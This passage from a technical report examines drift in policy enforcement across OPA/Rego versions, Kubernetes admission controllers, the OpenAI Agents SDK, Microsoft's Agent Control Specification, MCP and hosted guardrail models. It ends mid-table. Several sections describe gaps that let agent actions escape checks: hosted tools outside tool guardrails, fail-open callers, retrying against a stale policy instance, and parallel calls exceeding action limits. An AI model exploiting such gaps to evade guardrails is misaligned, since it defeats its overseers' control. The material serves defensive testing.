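A missing function is fairly easy to notice if the engine rejects the policy. Problems with a function that the host supplies can be harder to notice. Suppose a rule uses `http.send` to fetch a list of blocked domains, and the request fails. In OPA, an error in a built-in function normally makes the expression undefined, though a caller can ask for a fatal error instead. In a JavaScript host, the evaluation would stop if the host's own version of the function throws an exception. If the rule is a refusal, OPA would normally allow the message, while the result in the JavaScript host would depend on how the caller handles errors.

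An engine that passes the compliance cases can still differ from OPA. Regorus 0.2.8 includes a test that Microsoft labelled "OPA-INCOMPATIBLE". The test negates a list containing an undefined value, and regorus treats the negation as true where OPA did not. Regorus's result is more intuitive, and OPA's new import moves in the same direction, but the difference still matters to an organisation that needs both engines to agree. The compliance cases for OPA 1.2.0 also predate the import by fifteen minor releases, so they do not test whether an engine supports it.

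Even a single engine has interpreted the same policy in two different ways. OPA can optimise a policy when it packages it for distribution. CVE-2022-23628 describes a fault in this step that could reorder the elements of a list and so change the policy's logic, for example in policies that compared the parts of a web address. A developer who tested the original file would have seen correct decisions, while the servers ran the optimised version. Tests should therefore also run on the packaged policy.

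### The change to version 1.0

OPA 1.0, released in December 2024, changed the syntax of Rego. Open Policy Agent's *Upgrading to v1.0* explains that in older versions, similar-looking rules produced different kinds of results.

| Rule | OPA 0.x | OPA 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| `blocked.eve { true }` | a set containing "eve" | error |
| `blocked.eve if { true }` | an object in which "eve" is true | the same object |
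| `blocked contains "eve"` | a set containing "eve" | the same set |

The developers wanted a rule to have a single value unless its author writes "contains". Applying this to the old syntax would have changed the first rule from a set to an object without any error, and callers expecting a list would have misread it. The developers rejected the old form instead, which makes the upgrade more work but the drift much easier to see.

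In a fleet that runs both versions, the 0.x instances load a policy written in the old syntax, but the 1.0 instances refuse it unless the package or the instance's own setting identifies the syntax as old. Version 1.0 also removed eleven old functions, including `any`, `all` and `re_match`. OPA 0.64.0 and later record the language version in the packages they build, and that record overrides the instance's setting. OPA's developers therefore advise upgrading the systems that build packages before the instances that load them.

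Some organisations cannot choose when to adopt the new syntax because they use a copy of OPA built into a vendor's product. In February 2026, a customer of Harness, a software delivery platform, was still asking for the new syntax (Celadon Falcon, 2026, *OPA version upgrade to support Rego v1*).

OPA 1.0 also changed a network default. The server used to accept connections from any network interface, but by default it now accepts them only from its own machine. After the upgrade, a gateway on another machine can no longer connect, and if it fails open, it enforces no policy. Open Policy Agent's guide to the compatibility mode for old policies notes that the mode also restores the old network default, so an operator may run into the problem when turning the mode off after converting the policies.

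### How a new policy reaches every instance

An organisation with hundreds of OPA instances normally distributes policies as *bundles*, which are compressed archives of policies and data. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes how this distribution works.

1. A build system packages the reviewed files, preferably with a revision identifier such as the Git commit, and can sign the result.
2. A web server publishes the bundle.
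3. Each instance asks the server at intervals whether the bundle has changed, and downloads it if so.
4. If signing is in use, the instance verifies the signature. It then replaces its old policies and data without restarting.

The instances are "eventually consistent", meaning they end up with the same policy but not at the same moment. By default, each one waits between 60 and 120 seconds after a download before it requests the policy again, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*.

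Suppose the company ends its work with a partner and removes partner.test from the permitted domains. The build system publishes the new bundle, r42, at 12:00:00. Instance A polls at 12:00:05 and gets it. Instance B polled at 11:59:55 and waits 70 seconds before polling again, so it gets r42 at 12:01:05. For one minute the two enforce different policies, and an agent that A refuses can succeed by trying again if its second request goes to B.

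The average delay is easy to work out. If the waiting time D is spread evenly between 60 and 120 seconds, its mean is 90 and its variance is 300. For a bundle published at a random moment, the mean time until an instance next asks is

E[D²] / 2E[D] = (90² + 300) / (2 × 90) ≈ 47 seconds

About a third of the instances still have the old policy after one minute, and about one in twelve after 90 seconds. An operator can shorten the intervals or use *long polling*, in which the server holds each request open until it has something new, but neither makes all the instances change at the same time. If a permission has to end everywhere at once, the organisation needs another control, such as disabling the account.

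Two instances can also run different versions of the policy for much longer. An instance that cannot verify a bundle's signature keeps its old bundle and reports the failure, so the mismatch lasts until somebody reads the report. After a restart, an instance that cannot reach the bundle server has no policy unless the operator configured it to save a copy on disk. Without a policy, every rule is undefined, and Caller B allows everything.

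### Finding the disagreement in the logs

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes how OPA can log each decision with its input, result, bundle revision and OPA version. If the policy includes the default of false, the minute after 12:00:05 might look like this.

| Time | Instance | Revision | Domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59:50 | A | r41 | partner.test | true |
| 12:00:30 | A | r42 | partner.test | false |
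| 12:00:40 | B | r41 | partner.test | true |
| 12:01:10 | B | r42 | partner.test | false |

The revision column lets an operator see that B correctly applied the old policy in the third row, which would otherwise look like an engine fault.

A program can search for such cases by grouping the log by rule and input and listing every group with more than one result. If the bundle revisions within a group differ, the bundle is the likely cause. If they match, the operator can compare the OPA versions and the answers from outside services. This amounts to differential testing on live traffic, and it takes little extra work once the logs exist.

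By default, though, instances upload their logs only every five to ten minutes, so the disagreement above would be over before anyone could see it. OPA also discards events that exceed a rate limit or buffer limit set by the operator, and operators can exclude events or erase sensitive fields. The logged revision is accurate only if the build system sets it correctly, because OPA logs whatever identifier the bundle contains. Tools that never call OPA don't appear in the logs.

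### One constraint at four points in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines. Every change to the cluster goes through its API server, which can first send the change to other programs for approval. Gatekeeper is one such program, built around OPA. A *constraint template* contains the logic of a rule, and a *constraint* specifies where the rule applies, its parameters, and what happens when a request violates it. According to course notes from KodeKloud, a training company, Gatekeeper can deny the request, allow it with a warning, or only record the violation.

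A company might label its workloads by risk and forbid high-risk ones in a particular cluster. The template can express this rule in Rego or in CEL, a small expression language that Kubernetes supports natively.

```rego
violation contains {"msg": "high-risk workload"} if {
    input.review.object.metadata.labels.risk == "high"
}
```

```
object.metadata.labels.risk != "high"
```

The Rego rule describes what is forbidden, while the CEL expression describes what is acceptable. They give the same result for every workload that has the label, but different results when the label is missing. In Rego, the comparison is undefined, so there is no violation and Gatekeeper admits the workload. In CEL, reading a missing label is an error, and Kubernetes by default refuses the request when one of its built-in policies raises an error. Both engines are working correctly, and the results differ because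 the company never decided what a missing label means.

Gatekeeper can apply a constraint in several places, which differ in what they can see and do.

| Enforcement point | What it checks | What it can do | If the check cannot finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, through Gatekeeper | each change, before it happens | refuse, warn or record | the API server follows a setting, traditionally "ignore" |
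| Audit | objects already in the cluster | report | the violation may go unreported until a later audit |
| Command line (gator) | files, before deployment | return an error status | also returns an error status |
| Kubernetes' built-in policies | each change, inside the API server | refuse, warn or record | the policy's own setting applies, "fail" by default |

The last column matters most during an outage. Gatekeeper's default has traditionally been "ignore", so the API server admits changes if Gatekeeper is down or too slow. This is because a broken checker that blocked every change could also block its own repair. The built-in policies don't rely on a separate service that could go down, as DevOpsCube's tutorial points out, so "fail" is a less risky default for them. Moving a constraint from one to the other therefore changes what happens in an outage, even if the rule still means the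 same thing.

The engines also receive different input. An admission request names the user making the change. An audit checks stored objects, and gator usually checks files, so neither normally has that name. A Rego rule that refuses changes by anyone outside the operations team could work at admission but find nothing in an audit, because the user is undefined. A Rego rule can also use Gatekeeper's copy of other objects in the cluster, for example to reject a duplicate web address, but the built-in CEL policies cannot search the cluster this way.

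In Alibaba Cloud's comparison, Gatekeeper provides violation logs and audit events, while the built-in policies have no event mechanism of their own. A team that counts violations in Gatekeeper's logs could move to the built-in policies and mistake the drop in logged violations for an improvement in behaviour.

Gatekeeper's support for CEL began as an experiment, and *Integration with Kubernetes Validating Admission Policy* listed it in 2024 as an alpha feature that was off by default. Its main advantage here is that Gatekeeper can run the same CEL text as the API server in its own admission checks, in audits and on the command line, even on clusters without the built-in policies. For a rule about a single object, using one CEL text at all four points seems better than using Rego at some and CEL at others. Rules that depend on other objects still need Rego, so they cannot run inside the API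 server.

### How much a shared file settles

The cases above suggest a way to write down what one enforcement path does with a request r:

decision = c(E(P, x(r), d))

P is the policy text, x(r) is the input that the caller builds from the request, d is the data, E is the engine and c is the caller's reading of the answer. Policy as code aims to make P the same everywhere, so the company can review a change once, in one language. If the revision is a Git commit, the company can also trace a logged decision to the exact text that somebody approved. With separate checks in Python and JavaScript, it would have to repeat the review and tracing for each copy.

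Every other term in the formula can still vary between paths, and so can P while a bundle is spreading. For example, callers A and B differ only in c, Regorus and OPA differ in E, and a mail service that omits the cc field has a different x.

An organisation can test most of these together by replaying logged inputs through each caller's own code and comparing the outcomes. Ordinary inputs are usually complete, so replaying them unchanged would seldom produce the undefined values that cause many of the problems. Removing one field at a time would produce many of those values.

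```python
for event in decision_log:
    for field in event.input:
        changed = without(event.input, field)
        results = {path.allows(changed) for path in enforcement_paths}
        assert len(results) == 1
```

Here `path.allows` has to include the code that interprets OPA's reply. If it called the engine directly, Callers A and B would pass the test. The test also needs unmasked inputs, because a field erased from the log would look like one the caller never sent. For policies that fetch outside information, OPA can log the responses it received, so a replay can use them instead of fetching the information again.

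The test starts from inputs that callers have already built, so it cannot detect when the mail service has left out a recipient. Like other comparisons, it also misses mistakes that all the paths share.

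## Microsoft's Agent Control Specification: one policy across agent frameworks and languages

Agent frameworks differ in where they let a check run. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists callback handlers in LangChain, task decorators in CrewAI, plugins in Google's Agent Development Kit and middleware in Microsoft's own framework. AWS describes separate callbacks in its Strands framework for user messages, tool parameters and tool results. A team that writes the e-mail rule for one framework must write it again for the next, whose hooks may not cover the same actions. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) is an attempt to make one policy work in all of these frameworks.

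### What the hooks in OpenAI's SDK cover

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents in Python or JavaScript. In a *handoff*, one agent passes a conversation to another. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that an agent's position in a chain of handoffs determines which of its guardrails run. Suppose a reception agent hands a customer to a billing agent, which hands the customer to a mail agent that sends a letter and gives the final answer.

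| Guardrail | Does it run? |
|---|---|
| Input guardrail on the reception agent | yes, on the customer's message |
| Input guardrail on the billing or mail agent | no |
| Output guardrail on the reception or billing agent | no |
| Output guardrail on the mail agent | yes, on the final answer |
| Tool guardrail on the function that sends mail | yes, before or after each call |

Only the check in the last row can enforce the e-mail rule, because a tool sends the e-mail, and its text never appears in the customer's message and may not appear in the final answer. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

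Tool guardrails cover function tools, which developers write themselves. According to OpenAI's Python guide, they do not cover handoffs, hosted tools such as web search and the code interpreter, or the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer. A developer can also turn an agent into a tool for another agent, but that feature has no direct option for attaching a tool guardrail.

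Hosted tools include those on a hosted MCP server. OpenAI explains that its own API, rather than the developer's code, calls such a server. If a company replaced its mail function with a hosted MCP tool, the guardrail on the old function would no longer run. The SDK can pause for a person's approval before a hosted MCP call, but the developer has to set that up separately.

Input guardrails run alongside the agent by default in both languages, so the agent may have already called a tool by the time a guardrail flags the input. A developer can make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish, but this slows the answer.

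### Do the Python and JavaScript versions agree?

OpenAI's Python and JavaScript guides now largely agree on where guardrails apply. The JavaScript guide of May 2026 has the same rules for chains of agents and the same main exclusions for tools as the Python guide. This agreement is fairly recent. OpenAI's *Tool Guardrails* shows that the Python SDK had tool guardrails by October 2025, but the JavaScript guide of December 2025 had no section on them between output guardrails and error handling.

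The set of tools that guardrails can cover has also changed. By 25 September 2026, according to the security company Arcjet, developers could attach tool guardrails to tools from local MCP servers, which the SDK calls directly. An organisation therefore has to check the SDK's version as well as its language.

The JavaScript and Python SDKs have had different bugs, even where their guides agree. NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13* lists a JavaScript fix that makes non-streaming runs wait for parallel input guardrails before finishing a turn. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a Python fix that stops streamed runs from executing tools after an input guardrail is triggered.

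The guides' Python and JavaScript samples also enforced opposite rules. Their main example is meant to block requests for help with maths homework, using a small model to classify each message. The Python sample blocks a message if the classifier's answer is "homework". The JavaScript sample in OpenAI's March 2026 guide mistakenly blocked it if the answer was "not homework", as did the one in the May guide. The JavaScript sample in OpenAI's current guide tests for the right value.

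The one remaining difference between the samples is how they handle a missing classifier result. In JavaScript, the comparison would be false, so the guardrail would let the message through. The Python code would raise an error when it tried to read the result.

### Five languages with different features

Microsoft launched the Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026, with packages for Python, TypeScript, .NET, Rust and Go. It includes a policy engine, identities for agents, audit logs and a *kill switch* that stops an agent immediately. According to the launch article, the packages gave TypeScript and .NET developers "the same governance capabilities".

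Microsoft's feature matrix for version 3.1.0, also from April, shows that only six of the 14 capabilities were available in all five languages. Python had all 14, .NET ten, Rust and Go seven each, and TypeScript six. Some of these differences affect what an organisation can enforce.

| Capability, April 2026 | Python | .NET | TypeScript | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
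| Policies written in Rego or Cedar | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Privilege levels for agents | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kill switch | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Adapters for agent frameworks | yes | yes | no | no | no |

A company that chose the toolkit for its kill switch would have needed another way to stop agents written in TypeScript, Rust or Go. The matrix page was also inconsistent about .NET, because a later passage listed the kill switch as available only in Python. That passage was probably out of date, since developers merged the .NET kill switch on 12 April, ten days after the launch (Microsoft, 2026).

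Support can also differ between languages when every column says "yes". All five languages had a policy engine, but an organisation that wrote its e-mail rule in Rego could evaluate it only in Python. The April matrix marked privilege levels as implemented in four languages, but Microsoft's *Releases* says that version 3.6.0, in May, turned them from "stubs" (placeholder code) into real restrictions.

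The gaps had narrowed by 29 May, when Microsoft released version 4.0.0 of its .NET package with support for Rego and Cedar policies, making the April matrix out of date for .NET. But the package's sample Rego policy uses the old syntax, which OPA 1.0 rejects by default. The package also signs with a different kind of cryptographic key from the other SDKs, and the keys are not interchangeable. The April page had listed a single kind for all five languages.

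According to the April page, contributors should match the Python version's behaviour and tests. Someone then has to reimplement each feature in four more languages and notice every later change. ACS handles policy decisions differently.

### How the specification handles an e-mail

Microsoft announced ACS on 2 June 2026. Its central file, the *manifest*, specifies when to evaluate a policy and which part of the agent's activity to pass to that policy. ACS makes the policy decision, and the *host*, the program that runs the agent, enforces it.

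Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* defines eight *intervention points* at which the host can ask for a decision.

| Intervention point | What the host submits |
|---|---|
| agent_startup | details of the session before it begins |
| input | the request from outside |
| pre_model_call | the messages and tool definitions for the model |
| post_model_call | the model's response |
| pre_tool_call | one tool call, before it runs |
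| post_tool_call | the tool's result |
| output | the complete final answer |
| agent_shutdown | a summary of the session |

The e-mail rule belongs at "pre_tool_call", because that is the last point before the message leaves. A manifest for it might look like this.

```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
policies:
  mail_rule: {type: rego, bundle: ./policy, query: data.mail.verdict}
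intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy: {id: mail_rule}
tools:
  send_email: {type: Tool, id: send_email, clearance: internal}
```

The policy itself is in Rego. In this example, the mail tool takes a list of recipients in a single field.

```rego
package mail

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
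    input.tool.name == "send_email"
    count(input.policy_target.value.to) > 0
    every address in input.policy_target.value.to {
        endswith(lower(address), "@example.com")
    }
}
```

Suppose the agent tries to write to eve@outside.test.

1. The host pauses before the tool runs. It builds a *snapshot*, a JSON object with the tool call and any other context the policy needs.
2. ACS uses the manifest to find the tool's name and arguments. It puts them in a *canonical policy input*, together with the intervention point, the whole snapshot and the tool's description from the manifest.
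3. If the manifest asks for evidence, ACS gets it from *annotators*, which can be classifiers, language models or outside services. It adds their results to the input. The e-mail rule needs none.
4. ACS passes the input to the policy engine, which returns "deny".
5. ACS checks the answer and returns it to the host as a verdict in a standard form.
6. The host blocks the call.

Microsoft's launch article demonstrates a similar rule in Python and Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Both hosts load the same manifest, submit the same snapshot and receive a denial.

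The policy above would also deny every tool except send_email, because each intervention point has one policy and this one permits nothing else. An agent that also uses a calendar tool would need another rule in the same policy.

ACS fails closed. If it cannot load the evidence or complete the evaluation, it returns "deny" with a reason that marks the denial as a runtime error. This improves on calling OPA directly, where each caller had to decide what an empty reply meant. But the protection starts only when the host calls ACS. If a manifest fails to load and the host catches the error and continues, the agent runs without policy checks.

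### Carrying out the verdict

A host can still mishandle a verdict. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists five verdicts, and a developer who treats them as yes or no will handle some of them wrongly. Host A below runs the tool only if the verdict is "allow", while Host B runs it unless the verdict is "deny".

| Verdict | What the host should do | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | run the tool | runs it | runs it |
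| warn | run it and record or show a warning | blocks it | runs it without a warning |
| deny | block it | blocks it | blocks it |
| escalate | get approval, or block if nobody can give it | blocks it | runs it without approval |
| transform | run it with the changed arguments | blocks it | runs it with the original arguments |

Host B's behavior is dangerous, not just inconvenient like Host A's. If a policy returned "transform" to remove a card number from a letter, Host B would send the letter with the number still in it.

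Testers can check this separately from the policy. ACS has a "test" policy type that returns fixed results, so they can give every host each verdict in turn and see what reaches a stand-in mail server.

```python
for host in hosts:
    for verdict in ["allow", "warn", "deny", "escalate", "transform"]:
        mail_server.clear()
        host.send(letter, forced_verdict=verdict)
        assert mail_server.received == expected[verdict]
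```

For "transform", the expected message is the changed one. The tester should run the "escalate" case both with and without a working approval service.

### A shared core and shared test cases

ACS makes its decisions in a single Rust library, the native core. The Python, Node and .NET packages call this core, as CedarJava calls Cedar's Rust engine. *AGENTS.md*, the project's instructions for contributors, assigns decision logic to the core and surrounding work, such as fitting ACS into a framework, to the language packages.

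The project also has *conformance fixtures*, which are stored snapshots with expected results. According to the launch article, they check that the .NET and Rust packages return identical verdicts. The shared core prevents packages that contain the same version of it from interpreting a rule differently. The fixtures can detect, though not prevent, differences in code outside the core.

For example, a policy that compares account numbers can reach different verdicts in JavaScript and Python because the two languages convert data differently, even though the core works correctly in both. JavaScript's ordinary numbers cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³. If a tool call contains the account number 9007199254740993, Node's standard JSON parser reads it as 9007199254740992, while Python keeps it exactly. To catch this error, a test fixture would have to start with the model's original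 JSON text rather than the finished snapshot.

The published checks vary in depth. Microsoft's instructions for testing the built packages call for one allowed and one denied case in each of Python, Node and .NET. Two cases show that a package can reach the core, but they show little about how it handles unusual data. Microsoft's *Ship agents to production without losing sleep* reports 152 conformance tests for the toolkit's framework adapters. It gives no number for ACS, although the ACS code includes conformance and parity tests.

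A fault in the core would affect every language, so comparing the packages would not expose it. The fixtures' expected results therefore have to come from the written policy.

Rego policies need OPA, and the project's tests look for an OPA program on the machine, so two hosts with the same ACS core could still use different versions of OPA. Microsoft lists no installable ACS package for Go, even though the toolkit supports that language.

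### What the host still controls

ACS keeps no state between calls, so the snapshot has to contain any past events that a policy depends on. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is safe for posting a meeting summary until the agent reads a confidential document. To block the post after that, the host must record that the agent read the document and include the document's confidentiality label in later snapshots. If the Python host does this and the Node host does not, the same policy will block the post in Python but may allow it in Node.

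Requiring the label field to be present helps only a little, because a host that never records labels could still send an empty list, which looks the same as the list from an agent that has read nothing confidential.

A limit on the number of actions can fail when an agent proposes several at once. Suppose an agent is limited to five messages per session and has sent four. If it proposes two more at the same time, the host may build both snapshots before either message goes out. Each snapshot shows a count of four, so ACS allows both and the agent sends six. To prevent this, the host has to reserve a place for each message before it asks for the decision, and release the place if ACS refuses.

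The *adapters* that connect ACS to frameworks are another source of differences. ACS uses a framework's existing hooks, so it cannot by itself check actions that the framework does not expose. In the OpenAI SDK, for example, an adapter built on tool guardrails would miss calls to hosted tools. A company that needs the e-mail rule to cover those calls could require approval for them or put the check in the mail service.

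Two adapters can also report the same denial differently. Arcjet's Python adapter for the OpenAI SDK rejects a call through OpenAI's tool guardrails, while its JavaScript adapter returns a denial object as if it were the tool's result. Arcjet warns developers to account for this in output guardrails, because a later check may treat the denial as real data. Both adapters block by default if they cannot get a decision, but Arcjet's direct function for checking a user's message lets the message through.

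Finally, the host has to call each intervention point. The "output" point expects the complete answer, so a host that streams text to the user must hold the text back until ACS has checked all of it. LiteLLM's gateway had the same trade-off between speed and blocking.

### Changes since the launch

ACS has already changed in a way that could cause drift. At launch it had four verdicts, and a policy could attach *effects*, such as removing part of a text. Microsoft removed effects when it adapted ACS as the policy layer for version 5.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit, and added a "transform" verdict and Cedar as a built-in policy type.

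The documentation for both designs gives the same specification version, 0.3.1-beta, so an operator cannot tell from the version in a manifest which design its author had in mind. A host written for four verdicts may not handle "transform", and a policy that relied on effects needs rewriting. Before moving such a policy, a team should check that the new runtime either applies the change or refuses the action.

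The toolkit's version 4.1.0, released on 9 June 2026, added policy conditions based on time and cost. It also added version 5.0.0 of the component that connects the toolkit to ACS. Microsoft describes ACS as a public preview and warns that its interfaces and manifest format may change before general release. An organisation that adopts it now should record the exact package version with each decision and rerun its tests after every upgrade.

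### Agreement on a protocol

MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, addresses a related problem. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* explains that an MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description, an input format and the code that runs it. The agent's MCP client sends a call to the server, which passes the call to the underlying application. MCP has official SDKs in Python, TypeScript, C#, Java, Go and other languages, so a Python agent can use a mail tool written in C#.

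In the November 2025 version of MCP, the client opens a connection by proposing a protocol version. The server accepts it or offers another, and the client should disconnect if it does not support the server's choice. This helps the two programs read messages the same way, but it does not reveal which guardrails either one runs.

The version can still affect a guardrail, because labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive were introduced in the March 2025 version. A guardrail that requires approval only for tools labeled "destructive" will never require it for tools on an older server that sends no labels. A safer rule is to require approval unless a trusted server has marked the tool as read-only.

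The MCP project also has a conformance suite, which acts as a server to test clients and as a client to test servers. Its scenarios check the messages for tasks such as opening a connection, listing and calling tools, and logging in through OAuth, a standard for granting access. The login scenarios cover a security control, but a server that passes them can still e-mail an outsider, because MCP has no standard way to express an organisation's rule about recipients.

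Security therefore also depends on the individual SDK. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* cites CVE-2025-66416, a flaw in the Python SDK involving DNS rebinding, which can let a malicious website reach a server on the user's own machine. Fixing the Python SDK protects only the servers that use it.

Guardrails for MCP servers vary in the same way as those for agents. Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails* describes an experimental interface for checking or changing a tool's arguments and results in one server framework. Microsoft's .NET extension wraps all of a server's tools at once, including those the developer registers later. It now requires the agent to have an authenticated identity by default, but an earlier version could fall back to a default identity.

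Clients can also handle errors differently. Since version 0.8.0 of OpenAI's Python SDK, a failed call to a local MCP tool may return an error message to the model instead of ending the run, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*. An application that relied on the failure to stop the agent has to restore the old behaviour in its settings. A later change aligned the JavaScript SDK's settings for local MCP servers with Python's, according to NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.10.0*.

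Cloudflare's WriteGuard, which is in private beta, controls write actions through a portal in front of many MCP servers. This suits a company whose servers are written in several languages, because the portal works at the protocol level and the company doesn't need a separate guardrail in each SDK. The company still has to prevent agents from connecting to the servers directly.

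## Guardrail models served by several hosts

The guardrails in the earlier cases mostly apply fixed rules, so a given program always returns the same result for the same input. Some policies, such as a ban on threats, are too vague for a fixed rule, and organisations often use a language model to apply them. Meta's Llama Guard models, for example, label text "safe" or "unsafe", according to *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026). An organisation might run such a model on its own machines for one service and call it through a cloud company for another. Both hosts can have the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and still return different verdicts on the same text. A test that requires identical results, like Cedar's nightly comparison, would therefore flag harmless variation as well as real faults.

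### From a score to a verdict

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Let s(x) be the probability that a guardrail model gives to "unsafe" after reading the text x. A typical guardrail blocks the text if

s(x) > t

where t is a threshold such as 0.5. A host can change the verdict by changing any part of this.

A host can change x through the *prompt template*, which wraps the user's text in the markers and instructions the model expects. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt and Llama's inserts the current date. Unless testers fix the date, as these researchers did, the same test sends different text on different days. A host that truncates long conversations also changes x, and may remove the harmful part before it reaches the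 guardrail.

Hosts change s when they *quantize* a model, or store its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested this on chat models. Gemma-7B-Instruct responded safely to 92.9% of prompts at full precision and to 92.4–93.7% under four compression methods. Under a fifth method, 99.8% of its output was invalid. A guardrail with that fault would return no readable verdict, and the calling code would determine whether the content was allowed or blocked.

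The number format used in the calculations also affects the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that probabilities fluctuated roughly five to eleven times as much in BF16 as in FP16, though both are 16-bit formats.

Finally, hosts can differ in how they turn the score into an answer. A text with a score of 0.6 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 and allowed at 0.7. If the host instead samples the answer at random, the *temperature* T controls how strongly it favours the likelier token:

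P("unsafe") = s^(1/T) / (s^(1/T) + (1 − s)^(1/T))

With s = 0.6, the model outputs "unsafe" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at 0.1, the temperature used in the Llama Guard tests above. At a temperature of 0, the host always picks the more likely token, which should give the same answer every time.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same input, even with random sampling turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

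A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. Its *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, may split sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can affect the answer to yours.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

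Rounding is a fairly minor concern for a guardrail that answers with one token, because it changes the verdict only when the score is very close to the threshold. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning first has many more chances to diverge.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes whether small chat models refuse a request. An automated scorer found changes in 0.51% of safety labels, but manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 candidate changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, the label changed in 22 with standard kernels and in none with batch-invariant kernels.

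Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, found much more variation when models ranked ten candidates. Identical requests sent a day later produced the same ranking only 78 times in 100. Many candidates were almost tied and one swap changes the ranking, so a yes-or-no verdict should be steadier. But they also found that batch-invariant kernels on their own server helped only while it was quiet, and that concurrent load raised disagreement 8.4-fold. An organisation that relies on such kernels should test them under realistic load.

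### Testing whether a host serves the expected model

Since single answers vary, auditors compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced an early method for this. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, both from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, and calculates

distance = similarity within the first sample + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them

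Similarity here is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. The auditor then works out the typical distance between two samples from the trusted copy and flags the host if the measured distance is well above that.

For a guardrail with one-word answers, the formula simplifies to 2(p − q)² for each prompt, where p is the probability that the trusted copy blocks the prompt and q is the probability that the host does. This value is never negative, so a prompt the host blocks too often cannot cancel out one it blocks too rarely.

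In simulations with ten samples per prompt, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, about three times in four. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights at both precisions. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

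Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the host serves the model faithfully.

Later work has dealt mainly with honest hosts that configure a model differently. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a host added its own system prompt, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time. A newer method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), made the same error 53% of the time. *AgentProv*'s own test, which compares which of several equivalent tools a model picks, made it 7% of the time.

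A test that tolerates such differences can also miss a switch to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the two older tests to accept a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither test then detected a host that secretly sent 10% of them to a cheaper model. The company's own test detected the paper's four main cases of this kind at rates between 33% and 100%.

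Some of these false alarms matter for a guardrail, though. An added system prompt doesn't change the model's weights but may change its verdicts, so an audit of the guardrail has to account for the prompt, even though an audit of the model's identity can ignore it.

In October 2026, Parikh (*Forty Questions*, 2026) asked 96 endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound". Ninety-two matched the model they advertised, but 22 of the 96 differed measurably from other hosts of the same model. One cause was the reasoning setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints and never at three. Parikh reports that one endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, although the provider disputed this.

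Hosts also change over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them.

Some developers now test the hosts that serve their models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, received complaints about odd benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong settings for temperature and sampling. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the test suite the company released in response. The suite first confirms that a host enforces the right settings, then tests images, long outputs, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the tool-call test, which replays fixed prompts and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. The developer of a guardrail model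 could publish expected verdicts in the same way.

### Equal block rates, different misses

Suppose an organisation tests two deployments, A and B, of one guardrail model on 1,000 harmful items. Each misses 50, including 20 that both miss.

| | B blocks | B misses |
|---|---|---|
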